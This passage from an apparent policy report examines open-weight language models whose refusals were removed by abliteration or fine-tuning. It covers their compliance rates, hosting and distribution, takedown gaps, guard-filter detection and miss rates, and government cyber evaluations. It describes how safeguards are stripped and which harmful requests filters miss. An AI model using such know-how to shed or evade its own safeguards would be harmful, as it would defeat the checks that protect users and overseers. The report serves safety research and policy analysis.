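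Comparing group averages mixes the effect of modification with these starting differences. If *D* is the average compliance of the derivatives, *O* the average of their own originals and *C* the average of whatever unmodified models serve as controls, then

*D* − *C* = (*D* − *O*) + (*O* − *C*)

The first term on the right is the effect of the modifications. The second is an error that is zero only if the controls comply as often, on average, as the derivatives' own originals.

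Suppose three derivatives come from a strict model that complies with 5 percent of requests, a fourth comes from a lax model that complies with 70 percent, and all four derivatives comply with 80 percent. If each derivative is compared with its own original, the strict model counts three times and the originals average 21.25 percent, so the modifications added 58.75 points. Counting each original once raises that average to 37.5 percent and reduces the difference to 42.5 points. Using only the strict model as the control would give a difference of 75 points.

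Sokhansanj tested at least one derivative alongside its original. An uncensored version of the DeepSeek model complied more often than the original but still ranked in the bottom half of the modified models. The largest possible gain was 61 points, about the same as the difference between the average modified and unmodified model, so the actual gain was smaller than that difference. The gain was probably larger than average for Qwen models, because the unmodified ones refused the most and some of their derivatives were among the most compliant.

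A paired test also has to run both models the same way. Sokhansanj ran models in the GGUF format with llama.cpp and the rest with Hugging Face's software, so a derivative and its original could have run in different programs. Small differences between their results may come partly from the software.

### Derivatives tested beside their own originals

Lin and colleagues also compared their randomly drawn models with the originals. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each group answered without a refusal phrase.

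| Method | Source models | Uncensored derivatives | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20.6 | 77.6 | +57.0 |
| Abliteration | 12.5 | 68.0 | +55.5 |
| Merging | 62.5 | 65.8 | +3.4 |
| Compression | 71.9 | 68.1 | −3.8 |

Merging and compression made little difference because most of the source models were uncensored already. In one case, merging two models with success rates of 85 and 47 percent produced a model that scored 58 percent. The compression comparison measures only how much compressing an uncensored model changes its behaviour. Measuring how much of a developer's safety training has been lost would require comparing the compressed copy with the developer's release, which may be several steps further back. The averages also hide variation between individual pairs, and they have the same weaknesses as phrase matching.

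Young's November 2026 study has the cleanest comparison. Young gave the same 972 harmful requests to eight public abliterated models and their five originals, which had 24 to 32 billion weights. The originals refused between 74 and 90 percent. The public versions refused an average of 6.4 percent, as classified by the judge model WildGuard. Counting every answer that contained a stock refusal phrase would have put their refusal rate at 22.9 percent.

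Four of the eight public versions refused less often than Young's best edit of the same original. For Qwen3.8 27B, the refusal rate was 89.9 percent for the original, 14.0 percent for Young's best edit and 1.4 percent for one public version. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the corresponding rates were 84.1, 10.8 and 0.7 percent. The four public versions differed more from their originals on harmless prompts than Young's edits did, but their average scores on five ability tests stayed within a point of the originals'. A controlled experiment that limits the size of an edit can therefore understate how much published edits reduce refusals.

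Public versions of the same original can also differ considerably. Another abliterated Qwen3.8 27B, made with ARA, still refused 26.4 percent of the requests, while the other seven models averaged about 3.5 percent. According to its description, one ARA version of Qwen3.8 27B refused none of 100 requests, whereas Young's two runs with the same default settings left 59 and 63 refusals. Young did not rerun the maker's exact edit, so the maker's search may simply have found a better edit by luck.

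Ma and colleagues' merging experiments and Abliterlitics' comparison of 23 edits of one Gemma 4 model also tested derivatives against their originals. All of these tests cover only a few original models, and mostly derivatives made to remove refusals.

### Fine-tunes with no "uncensored" label

Most people who publish a fine-tuned model are trying to improve it for some task. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared such models with the safety-trained release from the same family, as a first step in testing a patch meant to restore lost refusals. They chose well-documented derivatives of two very small models, including a few whose makers had deliberately weakened safety. Three judge models voted on each answer.

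The table shows changes in two scores for some of these derivatives. A higher safety score means the model complies with fewer harmful requests, and a higher acceptance score means it refuses fewer harmless ones. "Function calling" means using other software through structured commands.

| Original | Purpose of the derivative | Change in safety | Change in acceptance of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
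| Llama 3.2 1B | Abliteration | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coding | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Coding | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Training on harmful examples | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Function calling | +18.5 | −29.7 |

One coding model lost far more safety than a model trained on harmful examples, and the abliterated model changed less than either coding model, so a model's stated purpose was a poor guide to its behaviour. The function-calling model became safer by this measure, but it also refused many more harmless requests, so it was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

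The safety score fell by an average of 3.1 points across the seven Llama derivatives and rose by an average of 0.7 across the four Qwen derivatives. (Han and Takahashi report an average fall of 4.9 points for Llama because they include the pretrained model.) These averages are small, but individual scores changed by more than 10 points in both directions. How far a model's refusal direction had moved was only weakly related to the overall loss across safety and ability.

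Other work also suggests testing each fine-tune separately. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of released models in which results varied between benchmarks, even within a model family. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that apparently trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up caused surprisingly large differences in safety results.

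### From compliance to harm

A high compliance rate shows that a model will attempt harmful tasks, but most of these tests can't measure how much harm would follow. Most of the tests also used plain requests, which safety training handles best. The modifications would probably matter less to someone who also used jailbreaks, which already worked well on the original Qwen in Ma and colleagues' merging experiments.

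Counting partial answers as compliance raises the rate further. Sokhansanj's 80.0 percent includes them, while Orr's 98 percent for freshly edited models does not, so comparing them doesn't establish which set of models was more compliant. A test's token limit can also make answers incomplete. In Young's own edited models, about two thirds of the answers that weren't refusals were cut off at the 512-token limit.

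Some categories are also poor measures of danger. Lin and colleagues included adult content and tailored financial advice, but a model can answer many such requests without helping anyone commit a crime. Their harm ratings do not measure whether the answers would work.

Sokhansanj goes further and argues that people need not choose between capability and the removal of safeguards. His evidence is a test in which only 0.6 percent of the modified models' answers were errors and 2.6 percent were nonsensical. These rates rule out widespread breakdown, but the other answers could still contain mistakes. Young's benchmark scores better support the claim with respect to general ability, at least for the four public models that refused less than Young's own edits.

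The Tech Against Terrorism pilot came closer to measuring the practical effect of an answer by comparing it with what a web search would have provided. About a third of all answers gave substantial help beyond that. Since 25 of the 27 models still had their safeguards, this result mainly reflects unstripped models and doesn't show how much stripping adds.

### Which derivatives need more testing

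Very large derivatives have had the least outside testing. Sokhansanj ran every model on a single machine with 96 gigabytes of GPU memory, and the largest model in Young's study had 32 billion weights. Anthropic's researchers tested a stripped GLM-5.3, but they made it themselves instead of using a published derivative.

Another gap is the testing of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The tests of uncensored models here mostly sent one request and classified one reply, and Young switched off the models' reasoning modes. A derivative that agrees to a task in its first reply may still refuse at a later step or lack the skill to finish. A model that refuses a blunt request might carry out the same task when it is split into harmless-looking steps. Paired tests of agents would have to follow both models through the whole task.

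Ordinary fine-tunes and compressed copies of safety-trained models also need more testing, since they are far more numerous than uncensored models. Han and Takahashi's main comparison covers only 11 derivatives of two originals with under 2 billion weights, and they chose derivatives with good documentation. Testing a random sample of popular fine-tunes and compressed copies, each beside the developer's release, would give a much better estimate of how often people unknowingly download a model with weakened safeguards.

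## How modified models are distributed and run

The files that makers upload are often too big to run on an ordinary computer, so before most people can use an uncensored model, someone has to compress and repackage it, or a company has to run it on bigger machines. How a model reaches users also determines who, if anyone, can see what they do with it or cut off their access.

### From a file to a conversation

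A model on Hugging Face usually comes as several files of weights, plus smaller files that describe its architecture, its vocabulary and its chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. The GGUF format packs all of these, usually into a single file. GGUF is the format used by llama.cpp, an open-source runtime that Georgi Gerganov started in 2023 to run Meta's first Llama model on a laptop. llama.cpp can split a model between a computer's graphics chip and its main processor, so a model that doesn't fit in graphics memory still runs, but more slowly.

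Most repackagers of uncensored models use llama.cpp's formats. Of the 8,644 quantized models in Lin and colleagues' census, 5,595 (65 percent) used K-quant, a family of compression methods from llama.cpp. Only 601 used AWQ or GPTQ, the two formats that reduced refusals the most as a side effect in Kadadekar's tests.

Two other programs save users from handling these files themselves. LM Studio is a desktop application with a search page and a chat window. Ollama can download a model from its own online registry and start it with one command. Besides the weights, a package in that registry can contain sampling settings and a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message).

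The same weights can therefore behave differently in two runtimes. Fafuła had to repeat part of the share-price experiment because of an outdated chat template, and Prasad and Pal found that sampling temperature could make a model's decisions unstable. A refusal rate measured in one runtime with one set of defaults only approximates the same model's rate in another.

### How much memory a model needs

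The memory that the weights take up, in bytes, is

number of weights × bits per weight / 8

For a model with 8 billion weights, this gives 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger. One common GGUF version divides the weights into groups of 32 and stores a 16-bit scale for each group, so the true figure is

(32 × 4 + 16) / 32 = 4.5 bits per weight

and the file takes up 4.5 gigabytes.

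The runtime also needs memory for the KV cache, which grows with every token of the conversation. Llama 3.1 8B stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers in each of its 32 layers, or 65,536 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, the cache for a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up about 1.1 gigabytes. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold this cache and the compressed weights, but not the uncompressed model.

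Compression also makes the model faster, because the runtime has to read all the weights to produce each token. If a laptop can read 100 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most 6 tokens a second from the 16-gigabyte version and 22 from the 4.5-gigabyte one.

A model with 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5,600 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1,400 at 4 bits. Even the 4-bit version would need 18 data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and that would leave almost no room for the KV cache. A mixture-of-experts design would reduce the computation for each token but not the memory, since the next token may need different experts. People can do almost anything they like with an 8-billion-weight model at home, but they will mostly run a 2.8-trillion-weight model on other people's machines.

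### What a local runtime leaves out

Someone who runs a model locally doesn't need an account that a provider could close, and no provider logs the requests. The runtime passes the user's prompt to the model and displays the reply. It doesn't check the prompt or the reply for harmful content unless the user installs a filter.

People who save copies of a model and of llama.cpp, a program that runs models, can keep using both even if the model's host removes it and nobody maintains the program.

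Running a model locally does not guarantee secrecy. LM Studio, for example, saves conversations on the user's disk, where someone with access to the computer could find them. llama.cpp and Ollama can also act as servers that answer requests from other machines. If the owner leaves such a server open to the internet, strangers can use the model without downloading it, but they can't tell whether the owner records what they type.

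Some people deliberately give others access to modified models through bots on Telegram, the messaging service. 10a Labs found 110 software projects that mention both an uncensored model and Telegram. People who talk to such a bot don't need to install a runtime or own a powerful computer, and they may not know which model is replying.

### What developers build with uncensored models

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 percent of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing software each made up 16 percent. Eric Hartford's Dolphin family powered 499 of the applications, or 30 percent. Ollama appeared in 43 percent of the project descriptions, while 14 percent mentioned downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

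10a Labs concludes that use followed ease of installation more than the number of models uploaded. Developers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama matured, before the surge in uploads that followed Heretic's release that November. Dolphin models were also available in Ollama's registry by default. Models from huihui-ai, a prolific uploader, were used in only 109 applications.

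The timing shows that Heretic did not start the growth, but it is weaker evidence that Ollama did. Ollama is also popular among developers who use ordinary models, and AI coding assistants were making all kinds of software easier to publish in the same period. A comparison with applications built on safety-trained models would help separate these causes. Dolphin is also an imperfect example of ease of use mattering more than the number of models available, because its creator had published 1,566 repositories, counting compressed copies. The data end in early March 2026, so they cover only about four months in which Heretic's models could have led to new applications.

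The number of applications is also a poor guide to the number of users. The 1,643 projects had just over 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, or about seven each. Those built on huihui-ai's models averaged 39, so that family may well have more users despite having fewer applications.

### How many of the applications are malicious

10a Labs classified 411 of the applications, or 25 percent, as malicious by design. It called the other 75 percent "ambiguous" because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It had no category for harmless applications. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also the much broader category of content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. As with its count of models, nobody checked the classifications by hand.

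Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious use in an earlier, smaller search. Two security professionals read 1,045 GitHub repositories and agreed that 229 used uncensored models. They judged that most of these had benign purposes and that 14, or 6 percent, were built for malicious services, all of them sexual role play or storytelling. The two percentages come from different periods, search terms and definitions, so they don't show that malicious use quadrupled.

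An application is often malicious because of the software around the model. In 10a Labs' data, one developer had built two hacking tools on an existing Dolphin model without changing its weights further. The developer used prompts, connected tools and an interface to turn a general-purpose model into something sold as a weapon. Tests of the model alone would not reveal these additions, and removing the application would leave the model available for use in others.

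Commercial websites use these models too. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind 65 web services that advertised uncensored text, partly by monitoring network traffic, and found uncensored open-weight models in 52 of them. Sexual role play was the most common service, offered by 37 sites, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site with over 14,000 active users had renamed two Dolphin models "LLMv1" and "LLMv2", which hid their origin from customers. Few of these businesses seem to have been restrained by licence terms, since 25 of the 52 used models whose licences did not allow commercial use.

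### Paid access without the hardware

Some companies openly sell access to uncensored models. Venice.ai offers 144 models through its API, including ordinary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 10a Labs, the Dolphin model that Venice commissioned from Hartford reportedly refuses 2.2 percent of requests, and another Venice model was made with Heretic. Venice charged $0.20 per million tokens of input for one uncensored model. A million tokens is about the length of several long novels.

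Repackagers treated the commissioned model like any hobbyist's upload and made 73 further versions of it. Those versions would not be affected if Venice stopped selling access.

The startup Abliteration sells access to much larger models that few people can run at home. Three days after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, it began selling a version with its safety training removed. Customers can use its models through a web browser or an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration AI launches service for uncensored AI models*. Prices start at $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). In October 2026 the company added a cheaper model based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accepts images as well as text (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*).

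A host can charge so little because its customers share the hardware. Its GPUs can process tokens for many conversations in one pass over the weights, while someone who owns a machine of that size pays for it even when it is idle.

The company's GLM-5.3 service declines to write about child sexual abuse and self-harm and can't produce images or video, according to SUN MEDIA. These limits leave most dangerous subjects open. Wright reports that the service complied when TechCrunch asked for code to steal passwords saved in the Chrome browser and for help growing a dangerous pathogen. A co-founder told TechCrunch that the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling what attackers do. That is a reasonable argument for providing the password code, at least to a customer with permission to test a network, but it doesn't seem to justify helping with the pathogen.

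The hosting company Abliteration has given up some of its control over customers by promising on its website, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, not to retain what they send or receive. Outsiders can't verify the promise, but if the company keeps it, it will have no conversations to show an investigator who later suspects a customer.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that legal obligations should follow a model through the supply chain to the companies that run it. Such obligations would have the most effect on the largest models, because few people can run them privately. They would do little about an 8-billion-weight model on a laptop. SUN MEDIA reported that when Abliteration launched its GLM-5.3 service, no US federal policy required AI developers to build in particular safeguards, and the government's voluntary framework for checking new models before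 release did not cover open ones.

Acting against one host at a time might not achieve much. One routing service offers abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from several providers through a single connection. It switches providers automatically when one is unavailable, so a customer might not notice that a provider had shut down.

### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed for hacking. Lin and colleagues treat uploading any uncensored model as a breach of that policy, while Stokel-Walker reads it more narrowly. The site's conduct fits the narrower reading better, because Hugging Face still hosts thousands of models with labels such as "abliterated".

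Hugging Face's actions don't consistently fit even that reading. In October 2026, it removed the GLM-5.3 derivative with "offensive cyber" in its name, but Stokel-Walker afterward found other makers still advertising models for the same purpose. The removed model's maker also kept an abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site that refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests in the maker's own tests. If Hugging Face removed the derivative because of its name, a maker could comply with the policy by choosing a blander name and leaving the weights unchanged.

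Part of the inconsistency may come from how the site finds violations. According to Lin and colleagues, moderators rely on user reports and do not search for uncensored models themselves. The site could therefore treat two equally dangerous models differently because somebody reported one and not the other. This is only a possible explanation for the October removal.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not visibly changed these rules. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on September 3 that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion. He promised that it would remain an open platform and keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". He listed safety among the things Nvidia's engineers could help improve, but announced no new rules for modified models. The unexplained removal in October is not, by itself, good evidence of a policy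 change.

### What a takedown leaves behind

When Hugging Face does remove a model, repackaged copies often remain under other accounts, and other sites may also have copies. Lin and colleagues searched five smaller platforms for the 11,598 models in their census and found 3,826 of them (33 percent) on at least one.

| Platform | Models also found there |
|---|---|
| OpenCSG | 2,473 |
| ModelScope | 1,670 |
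| Kaggle | 83 |
| John Snow Labs | 78 |
| WiseModel | 1 |

The rows add up to 4,305, which is 479 more than the number of models, so some models were on two or more of these platforms. The true spread is probably wider, because the search matched the names of makers and models and would have missed renamed copies. However, the census, and therefore the 33 percent, also includes pretrained models that nobody had modified.

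Many smaller platforms copy models from Hugging Face to attract users, so much of this spread takes no effort from the models' makers. A few operators could reverse a good deal of it, since OpenCSG and ModelScope account for 96 percent of the listings. After Lin and colleagues shared their findings with the platforms, OpenCSG and WiseModel committed to using them to improve their services.

Even an undisputed takedown can miss copies. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November 2026 scan of Hugging Face's 226,310 GGUF repositories that found malware in five. Two were "uncensored" models from the same account, less than a week old. Hugging Face disabled all five after 2,428 downloads, but one copy was still available through Ollama when Faisal wrote. Hugging Face evidently acts quickly when a file is plainly harmful to the person who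 downloads it, but it has no authority over another company's registry.

Hugging Face cannot remove models from BitTorrent archives, but those copies can still disappear. One BitTorrent mirror lists uncensored derivatives beside ordinary models from Microsoft and EleutherAI, with a promise that its links "can never be taken down." The mirror cannot guarantee this, because a BitTorrent download works only while somebody who has the complete file keeps sharing it. Far fewer people will share a 1,400-gigabyte model than a 4.5-gigabyte one, so the largest models are the most likely to disappear after a takedown.

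## Safeguards shipped alongside the weights, and whom they stop

Many developers of open-weight models also publish filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, advice on using these filters, and a licence that forbids certain uses. These protections can work well for a school or company that wants them, but anyone else can leave them out, which takes even less effort than abliterating a model.

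### Filters around a model

Most published filters are classifiers, language models trained to label text instead of answering it. An input filter checks the user's prompt before the main model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Meta's Llama Guard can do both jobs. It judges the prompt if it receives only a prompt, and otherwise judges the reply in the context of the prompt, according to *Llama Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai. The deployer's software then acts on the label, for example by replacing an unsafe reply with a refusal.

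*TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists four versions of Llama Guard released between 2023 and 2025. The latest, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion weights and runs on a single GPU, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* recommends using it with the Llama 4 models. Google's ShieldGemma comes in smaller versions, including one with 2 billion weights.

With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about whether a piece of text breaks it. *AprielGuard* (2025) points out that OpenAI supplies no default policy, so a deployer has to write one before the filter is useful.

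Meta also publishes Prompt Guard 2, a tiny detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections with 86 million weights or fewer. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model will read, such as an email.

Deployers can combine these tools. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says the company runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only selected content to its internal version of the reasoning filter. Sometimes that filter runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait but the company can still intervene later. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the slower filter for subtle subjects, or when a developer has too few examples to train a classifier.

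A filter doesn't depend on the main model's weights, so it keeps working as before if a company fine-tunes the model on ordinary data and accidentally weakens its refusals. Refusals weakened this way in most of the models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned.

### How well the filters work

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the broadest independent comparison, tested 33 filters from 17 developers on 1,100 clearly harmful requests, 300 clearly harmless ones, and a similar set of replies. An uncensored Dolphin model generated all the replies and many of the requests. The table gives the percentages that some of the downloadable filters flagged.

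| Filter | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4 | 2.0 | 82.3 | 2.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 0.0 |
| WildGuard | 92.5 | 0.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, an ordinary chat model | 93.5 | 0.3 | 94.6 | 0.2 |

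The test used only 300 harmless requests, so a filter that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3 percent. The best filters still have high detection rates and few false alarms, and they are fast and cheap to run. Qwen3Guard took about a fifth of a second per request, and batch processing cost less than a cent per thousand requests.

Using Llama Guard 4 to check both requests and replies helps less than the miss rates in the table might suggest, because its failures cluster by subject. If the two checks failed independently, about 5 percent of harmful exchanges (0.296 × 0.177) would get past both. But the filter caught only about half of the requests for harmful manipulation, such as controlling a partner psychologically, and about half of the replies to them.

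Meta's own results for Llama Guard 4 are worse than the independent ones. In the copy of the model card hosted by NVIDIA, the filter caught 69 percent of harmful English replies and wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe ones. On text in other languages and on images, it caught 41 to 61 percent. The results probably differ partly because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, which a real service has to handle.

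False alarms matter a lot when most use is harmless. If a service produces 100,000 replies and 1,000 are harmful, Llama Guard 4 would catch 690 harmful replies and block 10,890 safe ones at the rates in Meta's English test. At the rates in the table, it would catch 823 harmful replies and block 2,673 safe ones. Either way, most of the blocked replies would be safe, which gives even a well-meaning deployer a reason to turn the filter off.

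OpenAI reports that the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard labelled text correctly under several policies at once 46.3 percent of the time, and the smaller version 43.6 percent. These scores look low because one wrong label made the whole answer count as wrong. With five unrelated policies, for example, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each would score only 47 percent (0.86⁵). OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 reasoning model scored 43.2 percent. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

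Results vary widely between test sets. ShieldGemma 2B caught 18 percent of harmful requests in the broad test, but *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that it blocked over 98 percent of dangerous medical questions, with a false-alarm rate of 1.3 percent. The medical study measured the filter and the main model together, so the model's own refusals may account for some of that success. Results also varied by subject within the broad test, where ShieldGemma caught about a third of requests about self-harm and none about hacking.

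Public benchmarks may also make filters look better than they are. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters and reported a 57.2 percent fall in performance on prompts written for the study. It suggests some developers may have trained their filters on the public test questions.

Detecting jailbreaks is harder still. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught about 52 percent of jailbreaks on average across four test sets, and flagged about 31 percent of harmless requests written in a jailbreak style. The 31 percent figure depends partly on what counts as an error, since Meta built the tool to recognise attacks and a harmless request in a jailbreak format looks like one. General-purpose chat models did better at this task but were slower. Almost no filter reliably detected requests drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters,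 and the median detection rate was 11.6 percent.

### Willing and unwilling deployers

Suppose a school runs Heron, the imaginary eight-billion-weight model, on its own server with filters on its input and output. Pupils can use Heron only through the school's website, so they can't remove the filters. The school has in effect turned an open-weight model into a hosted one. A pupil who downloads Heron at home gets the same weights without the filters, unless he installs them himself.

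Casper and colleagues say that filters are very valuable to release with open-weight models, but that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. They therefore leave filters out of their list of research problems specific to open-weight safety.

It is unclear how many deployers install filters. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Waibl and colleagues give a figure, and Casper and colleagues note that the use of open-weight models is hard to track in general. Download counts would be a poor measure because researchers also download Llama Guard and WildGuard to grade other models' answers, and a company can download a filter once and use it for millions of conversations, or never switch it on. A useful survey would ask hosting companies and application developers which filters they run, on what share of their traffic, and whether they block flagged content or only record it.

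### Licence terms

Licences also depend on cooperation. Users have to accept Meta's terms before downloading Llama Guard from Hugging Face, while OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with a usage policy. Developers attach similar terms to the main models. An identifiable company with customers has reason to obey them because the developer can sue it.

These safeguards are weak against other users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade. In a more ordinary case, Lin and colleagues found companies selling services based on non-commercial models. Meta sent its legal notice to the Heretic project only after other people had been able to copy the project's Llama derivatives.

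According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts that developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release. It therefore encourages them to build in safeguards before release, document the model clearly and warn the people who will build on it. A warning helps careful deployers choose a filter, but it does not stop deployers who are careless or malicious.

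### What GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did with their safeguards in place

In July 2026, government evaluators assessed two leading Chinese models whose safety training was intact. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 behaved quite differently as an agent, never refusing any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit over as many as 300 turns. Refusing would not always have been right, because the tasks had no openly malicious purpose and defenders do similar work, but an attacker can also leave a malicious purpose out of a request.

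CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models with their providers' filters switched on. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between a self-hosted GLM-5.2 and a hosted American model. It doesn't show how GLM-5.2's safety training compares with that of the American models alone, or what Z.ai's own service would have blocked. CAISI also warned that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist jailbreaks. It called its results a lower bound because it had tried only prompts.

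More encouragingly, none of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2 through planted emails, calendar entries or documents. A model's owner benefits from this resistance and has no reason to remove it, whereas a refusal gets in the way of an owner who wants the answer.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before the planned release of its weights. The model was then available only as a hosted service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in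 one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and its builders had deliberately included a way in.

Removing refusals would have added little for tasks like these, because the models would already attempt them. This also limits what default safeguards can deter.

### Would casual misusers be put off?

Defenders of default safeguards can accept that an expert will remove them. A burglar with the right tools can open most locked front doors, but a lock still stops anyone who only tries the handle. Refusals might likewise stop people who would misuse a model if it were easy but won't look for another one.

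Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, states when this argument holds. The paper compares two open releases of the same model, one with default safeguards and one with minimal restrictions. It assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards and so gain equally from both. The release with safeguards is better for society when

(δ*m* − β*fd* + *b*ₛ − *b*ₘ) / ρ + *I*ₘ − *I*ₛ > 0

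The subscript s marks the release with safeguards and m the minimally restricted one. The terms have these meanings:

- *m* is the yearly harm from casual misuse without safeguards, and δ is the share of it that the safeguards deter.
- *d* is the defensive capability that people gain from the model, and β converts it into harm prevented per year.
- *f* is friction, the share of that defensive work lost because the model refuses legitimate requests.
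- *b* is the yearly value of all other benefits, such as privacy and competition.
- ρ is the discount rate. Dividing by it turns a steady yearly amount into a single present value.
- *I* is the expected one-time loss from not being able to recall the weights.

The following numbers are invented, in millions of dollars. Casual misuse would cost 10 a year, and safeguards deter half of it. Defensive work prevents harm worth 20 a year, and refusals block a tenth of that work. Other benefits are worth 29 a year with safeguards and 30 without, the discount rate is 10 percent, and the one-time losses are equal. The condition then gives

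(0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 + 29 − 30) / 0.1 = 20

so the safeguards are worth $20 million, even though any expert can remove them.

Ready-made stripped copies change this result. If a share *s* of the people whom the refusals would have deterred download a stripped copy instead, the share of misuse still deterred falls from δ to δ(1 − *s*). With the other numbers unchanged:

| Would-be misusers who switch to a stripped copy | Casual misuse still deterred | Value of the safeguards |
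|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | +$20 million |
| 40% | 30% | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | −$20 million |

This assumes that legitimate users put up with the refusals, but they can also switch to stripped copies, which reduces the burden of the safeguards on them. If 80 percent of both groups switched, friction and lost benefits would also fall to a fifth, and the safeguards would still be worth $4 million. The outcome therefore depends on which group switches more readily. A hospital's security team might be barred from running a model from an anonymous uploader, while a would-be fraudster has no such rule. If that difference is typical, stripped copies remove a larger share of the default safeguards' benefit than of their burden on legitimate users.

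How many people switch to a modified model probably also depends on the model's size. For a small model, switching takes little more than a search for "uncensored" and a download. For a model as large as GLM-5.3, most people would need a paid hosted service. The safeguards would mainly stop people who don't know about these options, don't want to pay, or act on impulse and lose interest after a refusal. They also protect people who mean no harm, such as a child using an application built on the original model.

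Nobody knows the real values of δ and *f*. Commey treats all the model's values as illustrative and says researchers have yet to measure how many attackers depend on easy public access. The paper's main simulation compares open release with safeguards, minimally restricted release and two policies that restrict access, across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of the combinations and minimally restricted release in 6.8 percent. But the simulation assumed that safeguards deter between 30 and 85 percent of casual misuse, so it did not cover cases where stripped copies had removed most of the deterrence.

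The evidence on friction is also limited. Hosted safeguards clearly caused friction in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Commey discusses. But the investigators succeeded with GLM-5.2, which suggests that its built-in refusals caused little for that task.

### Testing removal before release

Evaluators already separate what a closed model can do from what it is willing to do. CAISI had the American models' system-level safeguards switched off for its capability tests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. But it left every model's safety training in place and tested no abliterated version of GLM-5.2. This omission probably made little difference to the exploit results, since GLM-5.2 refused nothing in those tests. It matters more in biology, where GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but more than the American ones. The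 test doesn't show how many more an abliterated copy would have answered.

Casper and colleagues call for tampering evaluations, in which testers modify a model to see what it will do without its safeguards. They consider such tests necessary for judging the risks of an open-weight release. Commey wants developers to consider the results of malicious fine-tuning before deciding on a release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to review their release policy when they see people removing safeguards. Commey also recommends measuring deterrence and friction separately, because it's impossible to tell from a single refusal rate whether a safeguard mostly stops criminals or mostly inconveniences other users.

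None of these practices is standard yet. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to release openly, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta had recently released its Llama 4 models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

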